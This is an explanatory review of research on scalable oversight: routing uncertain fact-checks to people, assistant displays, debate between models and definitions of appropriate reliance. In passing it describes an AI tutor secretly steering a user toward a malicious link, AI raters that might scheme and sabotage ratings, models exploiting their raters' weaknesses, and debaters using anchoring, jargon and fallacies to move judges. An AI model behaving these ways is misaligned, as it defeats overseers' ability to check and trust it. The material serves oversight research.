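People usually did better with AI help than alone, but where the AI was stronger than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Scalable oversight is meant for the situation in the last row.

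### Why a pair can do worse than the AI

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

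There is also an arithmetic reason. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Such a person corrects some of the AI's errors and spoils some of its right answers. If the AI's accuracy is a, the pair beats the AI only when

(1 − a) × share of errors corrected > a × share of right answers spoiled

If an AI is right 73% of the time, people who review its answers will be more accurate than the AI alone only if the share of its errors they correct is more than 2.7 times the share of its right answers they change to wrong ones. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that ratio is 99, so someone who wrongly overrules 1% of its right answers would have to correct 99% of its errors to match its accuracy.

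Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is partly because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

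When people had both explanations and feedback, human-AI pairs tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.3), although the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the pairs did worse (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. In three studies with enough data to follow people over time, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This raises accuracy but doesn't necessarily make people better at catching the AI's mistakes.

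### Sending the uncertain cases to people

A developer can use hybridisation instead of letting a person overrule the AI on any case. In one version, confidence-based routing, the AI's rating stands when its confidence is high, and people rate the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on checking whether a chatbot's statements are true, a task that developers already need people for.

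Their test set was 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as correct. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain whether they supported each claim, and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The most common verdict among the remaining runs became its rating, and the share of those runs that gave that verdict became its confidence.

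The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people whom the researchers recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority votes.) Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 62%, and used people's majority votes for the remaining 280. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The benefit of routing is

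share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

which here is 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to flatter a method, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

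### What should the assistant show?

The people who rate the uncertain cases could also have an AI assistant. In early experiments at OpenAI, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in computer code (CriticGPT, 2024). But a critic that points out more real flaws also tends to report more flaws that don't exist, and people passed on some of these. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

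Google DeepMind's assistant produced a report with several parts, so the researchers could change what raters saw and leave the AI itself alone. They also measured accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, as Bridgers had described in her talk *Scalable Oversight*. Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at the same time, one without help and nine with different displays, with about 72 people in each. Four of the displays and the unaided group show the pattern on the 280 uncertain sentences:

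| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full reports with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

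The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Only the display with search results and quoted evidence made raters significantly more accurate overall.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts pulled them towards its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with no help, their accuracy rose about 15 points when the AI was right and fell about 16 when it was wrong. At those rates, this display improves accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 53% of the cases that raters see. The AI is right well above that rate across all 1,918 sentences, but routing is designed to send people the sentences on which it is least reliable. The best display therefore depends on which cases the developer sends to people.

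Quoted evidence had a different effect because it could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The assistant quoted web pages word for word, so a rater could read the quotations and reach a different verdict. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of help because a person can check it. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts had the same quotations, along with several warnings that the report might mislead them, but they still followed the wrong verdicts.

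The opposing reports did not mislead raters, possibly because they gave no single verdict to follow, but they didn't help either. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the two reports contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so raters may have ignored them. The study was a weak test of debate because it used a single pair of statements with no replies.

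The researchers repeated three of the experiments with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who were at least 80% accurate. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, higher stakes reduced over-reliance. Perhaps this is because checking a maze path takes only a little more effort, whereas checking a fact can mean reading several web pages and deciding which to believe.

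All nine displays also made raters slower than without help. Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from 264 people and took majority votes to measure the full benefit of evidence. These votes were right on about 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

### Practice made the assistant less useful

In a third round, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Without help, they judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%. Practice improved accuracy about as much as the quoted evidence had, though some of the rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

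Evidence no longer made a significant difference, probably because experienced raters could find it themselves. The full report, with verdicts and confidence, now made raters less accurate, and those who saw it were right on only 70.0% of the uncertain sentences.

The assistant had not got worse. A rater who adopts its verdict on these sentences will be right 60.5% of the time, whatever their own ability. That is about seven points lower for a beginner who would have been right 67.3% of the time, and about 14 points lower for a practised rater at 74.1%. The beginners also learned more from the report, which probably made up for some of its bad advice.

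Practice may account for half or more of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues let people from the earlier experiments take part in the larger evidence experiment, and compared the result with unaided ratings from the first round. In the third round, routing with practised raters reached 90.3% without assistance, even though each majority vote used fewer ratings, and 90.5% with quoted evidence. The evidence did help in the second round, where the researchers compared separate groups recruited at the same time, but that benefit may last only until raters learn the job.

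This suggests that a developer who finds a good assistant has to keep testing it with the people who use it. Jain and colleagues propose that assistants could also teach raters to do better without them.

### Why did a wider test find so little?

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources, including fact searches, questions about long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, and judgments about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and 420 people from Prolific answered the same questions. After leaving out one set on which the AI was almost always right, Xu and colleagues tuned the routing rules on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952.

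GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of these questions, people's majority votes on 49.9%, and the best routing rules on 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini amounts to four questions. With one of those rules, they were three fact searches and one graduate-level science question. On fact searches alone, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, the same as in Jain's experiment without assistance, but on 180 questions that is only three more right answers. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an overall effect as small as 0.4 points, so it can't show whether there was a small gain or none.

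The experiments' results differed most on cases where the AI was unsure. Jain's raters were 11 points more accurate than the AI on those cases. Xu's test included 122 questions drawn from those with the lowest AI confidence in each set. GPT-5-mini answered 37.7% of them correctly, while people's majority votes were correct on 35.2%, so sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy slightly. Many of these questions were hard for everyone.

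The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Xu and colleagues also let participants use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some of the participants' errors may therefore have come from AI models, which would make it harder for people to improve on the AI's accuracy.

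Help from the AI raised individual accuracy on the 122 questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model's main answer was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, though the second increase could easily be chance. Participants caught up with the AI mostly by adopting its suggestions, which they did 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

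Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI assistant break each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to human raters. This seemed to help with multi-step fact searches, because a person could look up the missing step, but it failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The assistant divided the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. It didn't ask whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and human raters couldn't make up for that omission.

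### What routing needs from a better model

Routing first requires a confidence score that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A calibrated score may not do this. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a developer can't use its confidence scores to choose which answers people should check.

Researchers measure this separation by picking one right answer and one wrong answer at random and checking how often the right one has the higher confidence. A useless score would reach 50%. On Xu and colleagues' least-confident questions from all the sources, the best scores reached about 80%. On the deception transcripts, which are closest to what an auditor of a scheming model would have to read, every score they tried reached only about 50%. Recalibration can't fix that, because the scores contain no information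 to recover.

Even in Jain's experiment, where confidence worked well, people never saw most of the AI's errors. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people rated and the other 125 were on sentences where it was confident. Perfect human raters could therefore have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by how often repeated runs agreed, which can reveal mistakes that vary from run to run, but a model that makes the same mistake every time has a confidence of 100%.

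Routing also works only if people and the AI make different mistakes. In one set of deception transcripts, the cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address, while those that only the AI caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. On fact searches, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed just one fact, and the AI did better where several facts had to be combined. A developer might therefore route by type of case instead of by confidence. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading cases whose answers they already knew, and the numbers are small. In that set of deception transcripts, people beat the AI by one transcript out of 60 in the main test. A developer would have to test such a rule on new cases before relying on it.

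The third requirement, a set of cases on which people are still better, is the one most at risk as models improve. Suppose a better fact-checking model is unsure about only 5% of sentences and is right on 75% of those. Jain's practised raters, at about 74% individually, would add nothing. Specialists who were right 85% of the time would add half a point:

0.05 × (85 − 75) = 0.5 percentage points

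A small gain may still be worth having if the errors are serious, but a developer needs known answers to find out whether there is a gain. Jain and colleagues expect these answers to become harder to collect. They treated the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as correct, so an AI that was right when the majority was wrong would be marked wrong. They say there may already be no good way to obtain known answers in some areas, such as moral reasoning.

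### Reasons to keep people involved

Jain and colleagues think people should stay involved even if AI raters become better overall. One reason is that AI ability is uneven, so a model that is better than people in general may still fail on particular problems. Another is that a model in training might learn to exploit its rater's weaknesses, and a person and an AI together may be harder to exploit than either alone. The deception transcripts give this some support, since people and the AI noticed different things. Including a person would help less if they mostly followed the AI's verdict, because whatever fooled the AI would then usually fool them too.

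Another reason is that people are the authority on what they want. Jain and colleagues say that people are by definition more accurate about human preferences, and they doubt that an AI could work out what people would want in entirely new situations without asking them. This is a strong argument for asking a city's residents how much they value cleaner air compared with cheap driving, but knowing their own preferences gives residents no special ability to predict how a congestion charge would affect traffic.

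The last reason Jain and colleagues give for keeping human raters is trust. An AI rater might scheme and sabotage the ratings. A person could too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. This would justify human checks even if they made the average rating slightly worse. But Jain and colleagues also write that if AI alone consistently did better than people and AI together, there would be little reason to keep people in most decisions. The trust argument is an exception, and its strength depends on whether human raters would notice sabotage. Average accuracy on ordinary fact-checking is weak evidence of that, so a developer who keeps people for this reason would have to test them on deliberately sabotaged ratings.

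## Does debate between two models help a human judge?

An AI assistant's verdict can sway raters even when it is wrong. In a debate, two models argue for opposing verdicts, so the judge cannot simply follow the AI.

### The bet behind debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A model defending a false answer has to defend every step of its argument, but its opponent needs to find only one bad step, which the judge can check instead of the whole argument. However, a false claim can be short and plausible while its refutation is long and technical, so whether the assumption holds depends on what judges can follow.

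Whether debate helps also depends on what the debaters know. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a model told to defend a wrong answer may believe it, and could then argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth. They recorded four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, then had the models debate with a weaker model, not a person, as the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended views they had already expressed, which supports the assumption that honest debaters have an advantage. However, when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's own views.

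Debate resembles an older remedy for confirmation bias, showing people the case for both sides, but it also lets each side attack what the other has said. The older remedy has had mixed results. In a study by Shi and colleagues (2024), people who read debates between AI-written characters on controversial issues changed their views no more than people who saw ordinary search results, although the debates gave some protection to those most prone to confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues' two short arguments may have helped people catch a model's errors, while Google DeepMind's two opposing reports made no significant difference.

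### Reading what the judge can't

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments with human judges in 2022, using questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset. People who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole story, then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments. Excerpts that a person had picked from the story did help.

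Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges completely. The human debaters could read it and show the judge short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, in which only one expert argued. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

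A debater who quoted the decisive sentence gave these judges a fact that they could not have found themselves and did not have to take on trust. Quoted evidence helped DeepMind's raters in a similar way. But a superhuman model's advantage may lie in its reasoning rather than in facts the judge lacks, and a quotation cannot prove that a long chain of reasoning is sound.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this difference in 2024, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. The tasks included mathematics, computer code, logic and questions about texts that only the debaters could read. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate helped reliably only on the questions about hidden texts. Results on the other tasks were mixed, so debate may beat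 consultancy without improving on the judge's own answers.

### Judges with an opinion about COVID-19

In all of these experiments, judges had little reason to care which answer was right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm views. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The model had relevant sources to cite, and judges could ask it questions.

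| Judges | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy, where judges hear only one side, came mainly from the mainstream judges, who became less accurate under consultancy. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

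Judges often gave up a right answer when a single consultant argued for a wrong one. In the 140 consultancy sessions where this could happen, judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time, and mainstream judges only 40%. Across all sessions, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy than consultancy did, though still a poor one. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

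The judges had strong general beliefs, which made this a hard test of debate. But sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so those beliefs had little influence on how they judged the specific claims, which made the test easier. Each judge also took part in several sessions, so the 448 sessions in each protocol provide less information than 448 sessions with different judges would.

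### A large gain that ended near chance

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports 507 human decisions about unfamiliar science and technology. Each participant judged one debate or consultancy. Before judging, they chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used this choice to group participants by whether their belief was correct, and kept the two groups roughly balanced.

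Participants then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. The first was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it had funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, each argued for one of the statements in three turns of no more than 100 words. Participants read the arguments and chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants instead questioned a single copy assigned to defend one statement.

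| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the rise in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.028). In that row, the number of people with the right answer rose from 38 to 53. Nineteen people moved from wrong to right and four moved from right to wrong.

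Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so a final accuracy of 57.6% is not impressive. Tossing a coin 92 times would give at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The low starting point also made part of the improvement easy, because accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 50% even if the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. But guessing would have changed about half of the 38 right answers to wrong ones, and debate changed only four. Judges were much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, which is better evidence for debate than the final accuracy.

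Accuracy before the debate was low because of how the researchers sorted people. Among judges with the correct general belief, 62% chose the right specific statement, compared with only 20% of those with the mistaken belief. Debate raised these figures to 70% and 44%, so judges who began with the mistaken belief were still wrong more often than right. The overall gain therefore depends on how many judges start with each belief. If 80% had held the correct one, and each group had responded in the same way, overall accuracy would have risen from about 53% to about 65%.

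Saying that judges "improved" with debate and "did not improve" with consultancy overstates how certain the difference between the two is. Final accuracy was nine points higher after debate, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24 points. Accuracy improved by about 19 points more with debate, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. But the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Debate participants also earned more on average, £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48.

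Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% but did not raise their accuracy. Debate raised their average confidence from 58% to 68%.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the subjects verified them. One of the general statements they labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. An informed judge who rejected it would have been marked wrong.

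### Panels of judges

More judges per debate could help if their mistakes differ. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had judged debates in different parts of the study into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

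Condorcet's jury theorem predicts an accuracy of about 65% for three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time. Weighting judgments by confidence brought an extra benefit in only two of 72 groups. Another analysis better supports using confidence, because keeping only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A developer who did this would need another way to decide the excluded cases.

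A panel's membership affected its accuracy more than its voting method did. With weighted voting, panels were right 86% of the time when most members had started with the correct general belief, but 44% of the time when most had started with a mistaken one. This is a serious limitation for overseeing a superhuman model, which may often be right about things that most people get wrong.

Letting judges confer with each other didn't make them more accurate either. In another condition, 127 people discussed a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

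AI judges would be cheaper than panels of people, but debate did not reliably help them. When the judges were not told to adopt a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Accuracy for Google's small open model Gemma fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. After a debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. The strongest models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, every kind of AI judge they tried did better with debate than with consultancy.

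### Rhetoric that moves a verdict

The debaters in these experiments had no instructions to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when one side exploits those weaknesses. They wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story and could not invent evidence. The judges read only the debate.

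For each story there was one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used one of four techniques:

- returning repeatedly to a fact from the opening speech, to make it an anchor
- reasoning with a common fallacy, such as a false choice between two options
- describing ordinary evidence in legal or technical jargon
- making a longer case with an extra reason

Each technique appeared on the true side in some debates and on the false side in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2).

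The separate estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, but any of the techniques may still have had an effect. The plan called for about 80 people to judge each technique, so the margin of error on each estimate was roughly twice that of the combined one, and a real effect of 8.6 points would reach significance only about one time in three. The experiment supports the claim that these techniques work as a group, but it can't show which of them work.

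Two features of the design affect how to interpret the 8.6 points. Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues tested the altered debates on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed it the other way, and they rewrote those that failed. The result therefore applies to rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and typical jargon might have less effect. The longer arguments also contained more facts from the story. A judge who had not read the story might reasonably give those facts some weight, so the largest of the four estimates may not reflect bias alone.

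After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a technique. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the rest had chosen it 63% of the time. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but people who had already rejected an argument may have been quicker to find fault with it. Judges whose written reasons relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others were right 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence.

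They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order. But each story kept the same order in all its debates, and there were only four stories, so two of the mysteries may have been easier.

### How debate can help and still be open to manipulation

Carro and colleagues measured whether people were more often right after a debate than before it. Liu and colleagues measured how far a verdict moved when one debater changed its style, and did not ask judges for an opinion before the debate. Both effects can occur at once. Suppose that judges are right 41% of the time at first and 58% after a plain debate, and that manipulative rhetoric moves verdicts by nine points:

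| Debate | Judges right |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Plain on both sides | 58% |
| Rhetoric on the true side | 67% |
| Rhetoric on the false side | 49% |

Even in the last row, judges do better than they would have without a debate, but the side arguing for the false answer has reduced a modest advantage for the truth to nearly even odds. These figures combine two experiments on different subjects, so they show only that the results are compatible.

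If both sides used the same rhetoric, its effects might cancel out. The assumption behind debate, that the truth has an advantage, would then hold even if judges were biased. It would fail if rhetoric helped falsehoods more than it helped the truth. Liu and colleagues' main analysis can't show whether that happens, because it assumes that a technique shifts verdicts equally whichever side uses it.

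Khan and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for optimism, since judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasive skill seems to have helped debaters arguing for the correct answer more than those arguing for an incorrect one. But the judges in that experiment had verified quotations. When judges have nothing to check, a debater arguing for an incorrect answer loses less by relying on style. None of these studies of human judges trained debaters against the judges, which would push models toward whatever persuades them.

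### An easy comparison to beat

Most of the evidence that debate is better than a single adviser comes from comparing it with consultancy in which the adviser must argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time. This comparison is fair in that a debate also gives equal time to a right answer and a wrong one, but few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong that often.

Rahman and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Their judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If a consultant is right on a share q of questions, and judges respond to it in the same way, then

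judges' accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

If the consultant is right half the time (q = 0.5), judges' accuracy is about 60%, ten points below debate. It matches debate's 70% when q is about 0.7 and reaches 79% when q is 0.9. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably defer to it more, which would raise their accuracy further. Debate could therefore do worse than consultancy with a model that chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues want new methods to beat this kind of consultancy, called open consultancy, but neither Rahman nor Carro tested it with people.

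Accuracy isn't the only thing an overseer provides, however. Take 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. In consultancy, the model argues for its answer alone. In debate, a second copy argues for the alternative, and accepting the model's answer means ruling for its side. At the rates in Rahman's experiment, the verdicts would be:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 900) | 756 | 630 |
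| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 63 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 793 | 700 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8% | 5% |

Debate gives fewer correct verdicts overall but lets through less than half as many errors. Which protocol is better depends on how harmful it is to accept an error compared with rejecting a right answer. Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend, their AI judges were convinced of a wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

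The figure of 30 accepted errors is probably too low. Rahman's researchers picked the claims and told each debater what to argue, so the false side often had to defend a claim the model would not have made by itself. When a model chooses a wrong answer itself, it presumably believes that answer. Its opponent, a copy of the same model, must then defend a correct answer that it doesn't believe. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, debaters were least persuasive when they argued for positions they didn't believe.

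## What is appropriate reliance when the overseer cannot tell who is right?

The experiments on debate, like those on assistants and explanations, scored people against answers the researchers already knew. Appropriate reliance, the goal of much of this research, also depends on known answers. Researchers have defined it in several ways, and the definitions differ on what to do with a model that is nearly always right.

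### From trust to two ratios

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Someone may distrust a bank's adviser and still follow the advice because it seems their best option. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that Lee and See never defined appropriate reliance. Lee and See instead gave examples of its absence, such as misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (relying on it too little).

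Later researchers defined appropriate reliance by its results. Wang and colleagues argued in 2008 that if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, the person should always rely on the machine. Talone added in 2019 that judging each case separately helps only if the machine's errors have a pattern that people can recognise. Otherwise, people should always follow whichever is right more often, the machine or themselves.

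Most recent studies of AI advice judge each case separately, counting reliance as appropriate when a person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) combine this with the older idea, defining appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate or, more precisely, more accurate than people. The two parts conflict whenever a system that is usually better than people makes a mistake.

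Schemmer and colleagues had a different objection to scoring case by case. If a person thinks a hotel review is fake and the AI agrees, the final answer doesn't reveal whether the person relied on the AI. They therefore ask people to answer before and after seeing the advice, and count only cases where one of the two was right at first and the other wrong. This gives two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

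relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A perfect overseer would score 100% on both. Since nobody is likely to manage that, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if it produces complementarity, meaning that the human and the AI together perform better than either would alone.

In a test of the ratios, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

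| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting helped people accept right advice (p = 0.05) without making them significantly worse at resisting wrong advice. On these averages, the group with highlighting also beat the AI, but only because the researchers chose reviews on which half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. The AI was normally right 86% of the time. If people had behaved the same way with advice that accurate, and their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have been right about 67% of the time. The same two ratios would count as inappropriate reliance, because the AI alone would have done much better.

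Other experiments have found that a change can improve one ratio and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations only listed important features, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A single score can hide such differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

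Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments scored each decision by whether the participant followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the approach behind Schemmer's ratios, and two asked whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. All three approaches require knowing the correct answers. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

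### A nearly perfect adviser

Suppose an overseer and an AI answer 100 questions, each with two options. The AI gets 95 right and the overseer gets 60 right, and their errors are independent. Before the overseer sees the AI's advice, the expected numbers are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 57 | 3 |
| Overseer wrong | 38 | 2 |

Relative self-reliance, which is meant to show whether the overseer can resist wrong advice, depends on just three questions. An overseer who keeps only half of their correct answers when given wrong advice would still keep all three one time in eight and appear perfect. If the AI improves to 99% accuracy, only 0.6 questions in every hundred test this ability. To collect 30 such questions, a researcher would need to ask about 1,000 with the weaker AI and 5,000 with the better one.

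High ratios also don't guarantee that the overseer adds anything. Suppose the overseer keeps their own answer on all three questions where only they were right, correcting three of the AI's five errors, but also on three of the 38 questions where only the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is then 100% and relative AI reliance is 35/38, or 92%. The overseer ends up with 57 + 3 + 35 = 95 right answers, the same as someone who always deferred to the AI and whose relative self-reliance was zero.

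Suppose an overseer works with the AI that is 99% accurate and never gives up a correct first answer. Just to match the AI's accuracy, they would have to accept about 98.5% of the correct advice they initially disagreed with.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Fok and Weld think that grading reliance by outcome is a mistake. On that approach, a person relies appropriately if they accept advice that turns out to be right and reject advice that turns out to be wrong. Nobody can apply this standard until the result is known, and identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose an AI advises a bank that two applicants with the same records will repay their loans, and the bank follows the advice. If one repays and the other defaults, then by this standard the bank relied appropriately on the advice about the first applicant but not the second, although it had no way to tell them apart.

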